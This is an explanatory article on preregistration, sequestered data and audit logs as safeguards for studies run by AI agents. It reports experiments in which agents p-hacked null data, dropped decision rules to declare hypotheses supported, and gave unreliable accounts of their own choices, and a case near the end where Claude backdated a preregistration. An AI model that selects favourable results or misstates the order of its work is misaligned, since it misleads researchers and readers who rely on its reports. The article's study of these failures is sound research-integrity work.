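# Sequestered test data, preregistration and audit trails as safeguards for AI-run studies

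## Many possible analyses and one reported result

Sequestered test data, preregistration and audit trails are safeguards for studies in which one dataset could have yielded many answers but the paper reports only one. Preregistration is a public, time-stamped statement of a study's hypotheses and methods, made before the researchers see the data. Sequestered test data are data that another party withholds from the researchers and uses only to check their finished claim. An audit trail, or audit log, is a running record of every analysis the researchers tried and its result.

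These safeguards predate AI, but they have drawn new attention because of AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan an analysis, write and run the code, and report the result with little or no human direction. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 that found that 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. Such an agent can try a hundred versions of an analysis in a quarter of an hour, which is a concern for fairly basic statistical reasons.

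### P-values and the 5% level

Suppose a researcher studies whether raising the minimum wage changed employment by comparing places that raised it with places that did not. Employment will differ somewhat even if the wage had no effect, because samples vary by chance. A p-value expresses how unusual the observed difference would be if chance were the only cause. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model normally includes a null hypothesis, the assumption that no effect exists. So p = 0.03 means that if the minimum wage had no effect, and the model's other assumptions hold, a difference at least this large would appear in about 3% of samples.

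Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it produces a false positive, a value at or below 0.05, one time in twenty.

The 5% is how often the method errs when there is no effect to find. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against confusing it with the chance that a given significant finding is false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect 80% of the true effects. They get 80 true positives and 45 false positives from the other 900 hypotheses, so 36% of their significant findings are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false.

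### The arithmetic of repeated tests

The 5% guarantee covers one test that the researcher chose before seeing the data. If there is no real effect to find, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, and m independent tests all do so with probability 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^m, which rises with each added test. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, imagines an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight, of which about a hundred will look significant even if all are false.

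| Independent tests, no real effects | Chance of at least one false positive | False positives to expect | Median of the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | practically 100% | 100 | 0.0003 |

Statisticians call this growth in chance findings multiplicity. The last column gives the p-value that a reader would typically see if the analyst reported only the best result. After 100 tests where no effect exists, that value is about 0.007, which most journals would take as fairly strong evidence. A stricter threshold of 0.01 would not help much, since the smallest p-value from 100 such tests falls below it 63% of the time. Readers can discount the result only if they know how many tests were run.

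Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so they are not independent, and the formula overstates the risk. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated a researcher who measures two related outcomes and tests each one and their average. These three tests gave at least one false positive 9.5% of the time, which is less than the 14% expected from three independent tests but nearly double the nominal 5%.

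### P-hacking

Every analysis involves choosing which people to include, which variables to measure and adjust for, which observations to throw out, and which model and test to use. One complete set of these choices is a specification. P-hacking means trying different specifications until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one.

A few ordinary choices can greatly raise the false positive rate. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 random samples in which the groups did not differ. Adding ten more people per group when the first test was not significant raised the false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. Freedom over whether and how to adjust for gender raised it to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. Combining all of these with a choice of outcomes raised it to 60.7%.

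In one experiment, twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The experiment took place as described and used a standard statistical method, but its conclusion is impossible because a song can't change when people were born.

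Simmons and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity about the best choice and a wish for a significant result, not to bad faith. In about 30 psychology articles on reaction times, they found researchers discarding answers as "too slow" at cutoffs from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each cutoff is defensible, so a researcher who wants a different result can choose another one. The consequences can still be serious. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites the case of the food researcher Brian Wansink, who resigned after journals retracted eighteen papers he had co-authored.

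### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can face these problems even if they run only one analysis. This is probably the least intuitive idea in the subject.

A test T(y; φ) depends on the data y and the set of analysis choices φ. In a preregistered test, the researcher settles φ before seeing the data. Fishing means computing the test for many versions of φ and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken describe a case between the two, T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs a single test but picks φ after looking at the data, and would have picked another φ had the data come out differently. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at a mathematics test when its problems concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but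 so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests whichever pattern appears in the data and never runs the other test.

Another minimum wage example, adapted from Gunsilius and colleagues, shows how much this can raise the false positive rate. An analyst looks at the data, sees that employment moved more among teenagers than among adults, and tests the effect on teenagers. If adults had shown the larger movement, the analyst would have tested adults. Suppose that the wage affected neither group, and that the two samples are independent and equally precise. Because the analyst always tests the group with the larger movement, the result is significant at the 5% level whenever a test of either group would have been, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With twenty such subgroups, the probability would be 64%, even though the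 analyst would still have run only one test, run it correctly, and described it truthfully.

Gelman and Loken admit that it is "somewhat paradoxical" to judge a study by analyses that nobody ran, but they reply that a p-value already depends on data that did not occur. It measures how often a procedure would give so extreme a result across other samples. If the procedure includes a choice that depends on the sample, the calculation has to include that choice. They add that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where effects are large, samples big and measurements precise, because real effects would stand out whichever analysis the researcher chose.

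An audit log of every analysis run may not be enough to show that a p-value is valid. The American Statistical Association's statement asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran and how they chose which to report. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but thought this disclosure insufficient, since a valid p-value also requires knowing which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

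### Exploration, selective reporting and leakage

Searching through data is still legitimate. Researchers use exploratory analysis to find hypotheses and confirmatory analysis to test a hypothesis they fixed beforehand. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe both at Meta, where teams compare versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. When asked about a metric that was behaving oddly, their AI agent searched freely and found in ten minutes that the system was counting some events twice. This search was exploratory, and a plan written in advance would only have hindered it. But Daley and colleagues argue that the decision to launch a product should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration that the team set before the experiment began.

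*Preregistration of exploratory research* calls it a logical fallacy to discover a phenomenon and confirm it in the same experiment. If an analyst notices a pattern because it is large in one sample, it will still be large when tested on that sample. In fresh data, a chance pattern would pass a test at the 5% level only one time in twenty.

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an estimate drift towards a number seen earlier. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 specifications. A researcher could truthfully report that three models from different families all showed human-like anchoring, and leave out the many specifications in which they did not.

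Data leakage makes the reported number itself wrong. Machine-learning researchers usually build a model on part of their data and test it on a part they set aside, called the holdout. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model or the analyst before the test. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study that tried to predict gene mutations from tissue samples. Observations of the same patients appeared in both the training set and the test set, so the score was a poor measure of how the model would do with new patients. The paper also treats it as leakage when a model uses a predictor that gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. By May 2024, the running list on the project's Princeton website covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

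A full count of the analyses would let readers correct for selective reporting, at least roughly. Leakage needs a different remedy because, as Sargsyan points out, no correction for multiple tests can fix a p-value that was biased to begin with.

### When the analyst is an AI agent

Human researchers have always had more possible analyses than time to run them, and this shortage of time was a crude protection. Daley and colleagues observe that analyst hours once limited the search through metrics and time windows, and that agents remove this limit because each new comparison takes one request and a few seconds. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents fit ten models in each of ten rounds, with every round building on the results of the last, and then choose one of the hundred to report. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis, because each step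 depends on results already seen in the same data. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, less than two cents per fitted model. Agents do use this freedom. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

A finished paper shows very little of the search behind it. Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs about the question under study, and the agents reached different conclusions. Reviewers then saw summaries like those in a published article. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. These rates are rough because the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. Even a careful reviewer could not tell from such a summary whether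 a sound specification was the only one tried or the best of a hundred.

A smaller demonstration shows how much a p-value reported alone can leave out. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey, telling one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other to find no correlation. The agents returned p = 0.0006 and p = 0.855. Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, which slightly overstates the disagreement. On a common scale, the first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for each extra 10 units of vitamin D, and the second agent's 95% interval, from −0.050 to +0.060, includes that value. The second agent had settled on a less precise analysis, which was enough to produce a non-significant result.

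Researchers can also reset an agent, unlike a person. A human analyst cannot forget data they have seen, and can only guess what they would have done with a different dataset. An agent can start again from the same instructions on an altered dataset, with no memory of the first run. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how far an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results. Gelman said a valid p-value requires knowing this. Resetting also helps anyone who wants to cheat, or who merely keeps trying. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, researchers can run a released model, inspect the output and revise the analysis as often as they like, so they may have done any number of trial runs before they date a plan.

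### What each safeguard should stop

Preregistration is meant to prevent p-hacking and forking paths by committing the researcher to a specification before the data can influence it, often through a pre-analysis plan that lists the exact analyses to run. Sequestering the test data is meant to prevent leakage, because the analyst never holds the data and receives only limited results from them. It also allows a fresh test of claims that came out of exploration. An audit log is meant to counter selective reporting by letting readers see the attempts the paper leaves out. It does much less about forking paths, because an analyst who studied the data first and then ran one well-chosen test will have a log with one entry.

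## How often AI agents select favourable results

Selection is easiest to measure in data with no real effects, where an analyst who ignored the results when making choices would report a significant finding only about 5% of the time. In experiments on such data and on real data, agents have selected favourable results anywhere from never to nearly every time, depending on the request, the model and how much choice the agent had.

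### Simulated trials with no real effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial put a random half of its 2,000 participants in the programme and tracked nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme changed none of these outcomes. The researchers told an AI agent to compare the two halves with a standard regression, but let it choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the people to include and the variables to adjust for. Their request was fairly mild. They said a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

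OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of the trials and its GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 74% and its Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

The error came from choosing among sound analyses after seeing the results, not from faulty statistics. Gunsilius and colleagues also took analyses that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on thousands of new datasets that contained no real effect. The analyses gave false positives between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, about what a sound test should give. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes the same distinction between an analyst's intelligence, meaning competent use of methods, and integrity under pressure.

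Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests. If the tests were independent, an agent that ran each one once and reported the best result would find something significant about 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna probably searched through subgroups and adjustments as well. Sol, Sonnet and Opus usually counted their own tests when they reported a significant finding, and their median counts ranged from 312 to 378. With that many tests, a significant result is nearly always available. If Opus searched as widely in the other trials, it must have passed over many significant results it could have reported.

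The agents disclosed their search, but a hurried reader could easily miss it. Sol, Sonnet and Opus calculated a p-value adjusted for the number of tests in nearly all their significant reports, and Luna did so in 58%. None of them used the adjusted value as the headline result. Depending on the agent, 7% to 25% of the significant reports mentioned the adjusted value in the opening, and 31% to 85% opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding.

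Simulated data can be unnaturally tidy, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with Luna on data from three published experiments about workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping. They shuffled who had received the treatment, or invented a treatment that never took place, so that no effect could exist. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

### A study with fewer choices

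Agents selected favourable results much less when they reanalysed a classic study of the minimum wage. In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger published a survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents these data and told them to compare the change in employment in the two states and report the most statistically compelling finding they could justify. The researchers then reran Luna on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants to see whether it chose an analysis more often when the result looked good.

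Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis looked at least as significant as in the full data, and in 7.2% of the others. In the simulated trials the corresponding figures were 10.1% and 0.3%, so the choice depended far more on the result. The comparison of two states had already fixed much of the design. Among the remaining options, Luna often measured employment as full-time-equivalent staff without managers, doing so 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a more significant result.

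Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting on these data. In one report it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Sonnet may have recognised the data, since it named Card and Krueger's paper in 19% of its runs, but it behaved almost identically after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the variables, dates and places. Yet the same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials. The minimum wage request was openly for the most compelling statistics, and that bluntness may have prompted the refusal. The tighter design may also have left Sonnet less to choose from. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

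### Requests for a particular answer

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, reanalysed data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. The estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, according to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026). Here too, the agents refused open requests to p-hack, but they complied under some other wordings. When they complied, the results were more inflated where the study's design left more room for choice, which fits Luna's relative restraint on the minimum wage data.

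In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied how strongly the instructions encouraged AI agents to support a hypothesis, across 4,946 runs. Each agent tested one of three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers down, or that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The instructions either were neutral, described the hypothesis as implausible, described it as plausible, asked for analyses that would support it, or openly encouraged p-hacking.

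Agents openly encouraged to find support declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the sceptical instruction, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for programming. Merely calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made little difference. An AI auditor that read the full record of every run rejected 57% of the runs with open encouragement, compared with 21% to 23% of those whose instructions did not ask for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so some of the steered analyses had no fault that the auditor could find.

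An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already tested on the same data. Under neutral instructions, most of both agents' estimates could not be distinguished from zero, and the same was true of the human teams' estimates. When the instructions asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%.

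Claude Code changed how it reached a verdict from its estimates. An analyst can fix a rule for this step, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that, under the confirmatory request, Claude Code left such rules out rather than relaxing them. A reader with a complete list of its estimates would not have noticed anything odd.

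Claude Code also ran more analyses than it had planned, averaging 53 specifications per run, 2.6 times as many as its written plans implied. The human teams ran 1.8 times as many as their plans implied, while Codex, with 18 per run, kept to its plans on average.

Balani and Panda found that a model's conclusions can shift with its instructions even when it has no analysis to choose. They gave a model fixed tables of results with one of four instructions and had another model judge the 480 responses. When the table showed a real effect and the model was told to criticise harshly, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect. Telling the model to search for significance did not have the opposite effect. When it was told to do so with a table from a study too small to settle the question, all 30 responses misjudged the result, but mostly by stating too confidently that no effect existed.

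Someone who wants to find no effect can also steer an agent, as the vitamin D experiment by Fa and Culjak showed. Both agents could vary the survey weights, the sample, the adjustments and how they scored depression, as long as each choice was defensible. Fa and Culjak reported one result for each goal, which is enough to show that this can happen but not to estimate how often.

### Ordinary requests and newer models

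The largest gaps that Bertran and colleagues found came from telling agents to p-hack, a deliberate misuse that few researchers would attempt. The request for one compelling finding is closer to what an honest but busy researcher might type. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski made an even more ordinary request, asking Claude Code whether a behavioural dataset on 100 people held any interesting patterns. Although Kucharski had not asked for a significant result, the agent compared every pair of variables and led with the strongest significant result, that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Nine variables make 36 pairs, and if none were related, the smallest of 36 independent p-values would typically be about that low.

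The rates of 54% to 98% apply to studies in which the agent picks the finding, and would be a poor guide to AI-assisted research in general. If the researcher specified the exact test, the agent would have nothing to select, but Gunsilius and colleagues say that researchers do not typically use agents this way. In other work, AI has less influence over the result. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, found that they used chatbots particularly for writing code and editing prose, where the researcher may still decide what to test.

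Some of the other results may already be out of date, because newer models have replaced most of those tested. Bertran and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, and Alizadeh and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. Results can differ greatly between models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment by Miao and colleagues, giving agents opposing beliefs about whether immigration lowers support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration beliefs found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration beliefs found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief.

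At least one newer model still selects results, since Luna also had false positives in 98% of the simulated trials. It seems to select for statistical significance more than for agreement with the client. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues posed as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank and asked Luna for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare, found lower support where there were more immigrants on all six, and led with the clearest result, even though it ran against the think tank's position. In its log, Luna called the extra regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But in reruns on subsets of the countries, it was about 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked this significant, so its account of its choices was not reliable.

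Reviewers may also find fewer faults in newer agents' analyses. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of Luna's minimum wage analyses sound, compared with the 86% that passed in the study by Miao and colleagues, although the tasks differed.

### Why agents disagree

Agents given the same data can reach different answers without any pressure or selection. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same neutral instructions and ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, the 90 agents that measured it in dollars found that it grew by about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it fell by about 5% a year. Both can be right, because the price of a share can rise while fewer shares change hands. The agents also measured the quoted bid-ask spread, which is the gap between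 the best buying and selling prices. The instructions defined this measure exactly, and all 150 agents found a decline of similar size.

The choice of statistic also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. A model that always uses the same statistic will give a different answer from other models, but this is not p-hacking, because the choice doesn't depend on what the data show. A spread of conclusions among agents is therefore weak evidence of selection. The reruns by Gunsilius and colleagues are better evidence because they test whether the choice changes with the result.

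Because results vary between agents, the person who runs them can still choose which results to report. The first round of analysis in Gao and Xiao's experiment typically cost about $3 per agent. A researcher who wanted to report falling trading volume and drew agents at random from the experiment's pool would have needed two or three runs on average to get that result, without any agent p-hacking. Gunsilius and colleagues' false positive rates don't include this kind of selection, because they count one run per dataset, with a request fixed in advance.

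## The case for fixing the analysis plan in advance

The agents in these experiments could select favourable results because they chose their analyses after seeing the data. Preregistration removes that choice, and the simulated employment trials suggest how much this could matter. In those trials, GPT-6-Luna nearly always found a significant effect, but its analyses erred at about the normal rate when Gunsilius and colleagues ran them unchanged on new data.

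### Why the p-value keeps its meaning

Suppose there is no effect, and write p(y; φ) for the p-value that the analysis choices φ give on the data y. For a sound test,

P( p(y; φ) ≤ 0.05 ) = 0.05 for each fixed φ.

A test keeps its stated false positive rate under any single set of analysis choices φ, even an odd one, if the choices are fixed in advance. It may not keep that rate when the choices depend on the data y, so that φ becomes φ(y), as in the garden of forking paths. A plan written before the data are seen makes φ constant again. It also answers Gelman's objection that the researchers might have run a different test on different data, because the plan commits them to the same test either way.

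In the earlier minimum wage example, an analyst who tested whichever of two groups showed the larger movement had a false positive rate of 9.75%. An analyst who registers the test on teenagers has a rate of 5%, even if employment moves more among adults. A plan can also let the choice depend on the data, as long as it states the rule and the false positive calculation accounts for it. The analyst could register "test whichever group moves more" and lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0253, since 1 − (1 − 0.0253)² ≈ 0.05.

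Nosek and colleagues, leading advocates of preregistration, wrote in 2018 that "Standard tools of statistical inference assume prediction". *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes this line to dispute it, arguing that preregistration is not necessary for valid inference. This is clearly right in one sense, because a researcher who privately settles on a test and sticks to it also gets a valid p-value. But a public plan lets readers check that the researcher stuck to it, which they can't do when the decision is private.

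A plan can also make a test harder to pass. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, a preregistered claim carries more weight the more specific and falsifiable it is. Far fewer results would fit a prediction that the minimum wage lowers teenage employment by 1% to 3% than would fit a prediction that it changes employment somehow.

### What a binding plan contains

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, ask for plans that describe every phase of the study in detail (specific), allow only one interpretation of each part (precise) and rule out any departure from the plan (exhaustive). In their example, a plan that states only "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" leaves the researcher free to drop some questions, combine the rest in several ways and handle missing answers however works best.

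Bakker and colleagues list 29 choices that researchers should settle in a plan, from the direction of the hypothesis to the statistical software, and score each from 0 to 3. A plan that doesn't mention outliers, for example, scores 0 on that choice. A plan scores 1 if it leaves open either what counts as an outlier or what the researchers will do about it, and 2 if another researcher could reproduce both decisions. It scores 3 if the researchers also state in it that they will use no other method.

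One study scored 106 plans from OSF, a public registry. Half came from a form with 26 detailed questions, and half from a form with little guidance. The detailed form left researchers less freedom, but neither form removed all of it. Two people reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained. This is a serious weakness, because readers who can't count the hypotheses can't tell whether the paper reports them all.

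### Registrations, plans and registered reports

A bare registration may do little more than record that a study exists. OSF's open-ended form, for example, requires only a narrative summary. Such a registration still lets readers find studies that never reached a journal, but it leaves most of the 29 choices open. A pre-analysis plan settles them by listing the exact tests, exclusions and adjustments. Medical researchers often publish such plans before a trial begins, though *How can we make sound replication decisions?* notes that departures from them are very common.

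In a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the results exist and, if they approve it, commits to publishing the study regardless of the outcome. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* describes this as probably the most effective format for testing a theory, because supporters and opponents can agree on a fair test in advance. The format also weakens the motive for p-hacking, or for asking an AI agent for one compelling finding, since the researcher no longer needs a significant result to get published.

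### A template for experiments on AI agents

Using language models as experimental subjects adds choices that psychologists never had. Vaccaro's anchoring experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, making 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro scored each on an index where 0 means the anchor had no effect and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Some specifications scored below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, and others scored above 1. Each specification used a single question, so results averaged over all five would vary less.

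Researchers using Vaccaro's template, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, fix several choices before collecting data. They give the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access, because a provider may change a model without renaming it. For a model they can download, they give a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They record every prompt word for word, along with decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. They also say whether they will exclude, retry or count answers in which the model refuses or doesn't follow the required format. If another model grades the answers, they fix its version and prompt too.

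The template allows changes that follow a rule set in advance. A researcher may register, for example, that if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, the main study will give the model 500 more tokens of context. Researchers who want to show that a result holds across models or prompts must list all the variants beforehand and report every one.

Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in piloting. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but they may have registered the one that gave the expected pattern. Disclosure matters more with models than with people because a pilot on a language model usually tests the same subject as the main study, whereas researchers who pilot on human volunteers learn nothing about the particular people in the main study. With a model, the registered experiment may only repeat a result the researcher has already seen.

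Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because high costs used to discourage researchers from searching through many versions of an experiment, and now something else has to discourage them. Sharing the code would not be enough, since it lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show the earlier versions.

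### Preregistering for the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a way to avoid the piloting problem in studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort texts into categories for a statistical test. They suggest registering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet.

The researcher first develops the prompts and settings on current models, then registers them along with the analysis and a description of which future models would qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it. An outsider must be able to tell whether a new model qualifies, so Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid answers.

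Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by a person or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written them all, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day that was lower in calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should be lower about half the time. The researchers counted a result as a "hack" if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

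Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts hinted at the desired answer, while other configurations only made the output more random or presented ten items at once. A configuration that hacked one model failed to hack the next model released in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries.

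Most of these models were already out, so Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary result is partly luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so many of the 44 hacks may have been chance results that would not have recurred anyway. 24% of all usable diary results reached the 53% threshold, and configurations that had reached it on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time. Past success therefore gave a configuration almost no advantage, which is what a plan should achieve. But the plan could not correct a threshold that was too low. Thomas and colleagues point out that a conventional 5% test would have required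 59%. For the reviews, 12% of results reached the 3% threshold but 26% of hacks carried over, so some of the bias did pass to the next model.

Waiting for a better model without registering a plan would not have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a determined researcher could try many more than 11. The protocol also has fairly small drawbacks. When Thomas and colleagues built diary datasets with a real difference, the next model confirmed it about as often as a second run of the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next release.

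This works only when the model produces the data. An agent reanalysing Card and Krueger's restaurant survey would get no new data from a new model.

### Registries for machines

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a central registry for AI-generated hypotheses. An AI system would have to register each hypothesis in a structured, machine-readable form before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. They say the extra work has discouraged human teams outside medicine from preregistering. An AI research system could register a hypothesis with one automatic call, so skipping registration would have to be deliberate.

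The registry would also keep failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish and which developers could use to train later models. Bisht and colleagues admit that it would be hard to get everyone to agree on and use one registry.

Machine-readable plans can also be more precise than plans written in prose. In *CONFIRM*, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), an agent turns a question about brain scans into a plan that software can execute. One plan tests whether the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. It specifies the groups to compare, the expected direction of the difference, the variables to adjust for, and separate datasets for the first test and the replication. Software rejects incomplete plans, locks complete ones and runs the analysis. The agent then only proposes follow-up plans and describes the results.

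Five fixed checks then determine whether the agent may report the finding. One adjusts for the number of tests, using the largest of three counts: the number declared in the plan, the number in the agent's history and the number the software ran. The agent therefore can't gain by declaring too few tests.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims they had deliberately built with flaws. It wrongly supported at most 3% of them, compared with 23% to 38% for other methods. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because they designed most of the flaws to match its checks. The system was also cautious about claims that published research supports, confirming at most 61% of them.

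### What a time stamp proves

A time stamp proves that a plan existed at a certain moment, but not that nobody had already run the analysis. This hardly matters in a clinical trial registered before the first patient joins, because there are no results to see. When the data already exist, *Lessons learned*, an account of one brain-imaging centre's reforms, calls for researchers to register their plans before observing the data, but a time stamp can't show whether they did.

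Agents make this gap much easier to exploit. A researcher could have an agent find the best result, write a plan around it and register the plan within the hour, and every date on the record would be genuine. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they have not begun collecting data, which makes cheating riskier but still relies on their honesty.

It also matters who records the plan's date. The plan for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) is dated only in the project's own code repository, which the paper concedes is weaker than registering with a third party. Other projects use software to enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program won't run an experiment if even one byte of the protocol has changed. *SlowLab* (2026) describes a similar lock on 167 files, but the lock didn't cover the preregistration documents themselves. Such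 locks make the official run follow the plan, but they can't rule out an earlier run on an unlocked copy.

### A registration that came a day late

In one recent project, the order of plan and result went wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how well AI models find faults in code, results and data that other models have produced. Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and an OpenAI model reviewed the reports. Almost every study had a preregistered plan that stated the conditions under which its hypotheses would fail, and five hypotheses failed.

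One analysis asked whether the AI auditor tended to miss faults in programs whose instructions left the correct behaviour unclear. Another model rated the instructions as unclear for 43 of 68 missed faults and 23 of 53 caught ones, a difference of 19.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 38.1). Claude registered this analysis a day after computing the difference, in a document that wrongly presented the plan as coming first. Dong reports that the project has withdrawn the document and that the analysis is not registered anywhere. An earlier amendment had fixed the basic method but left some of the alternative comparisons open, which matters because the interval comes so close to zero.

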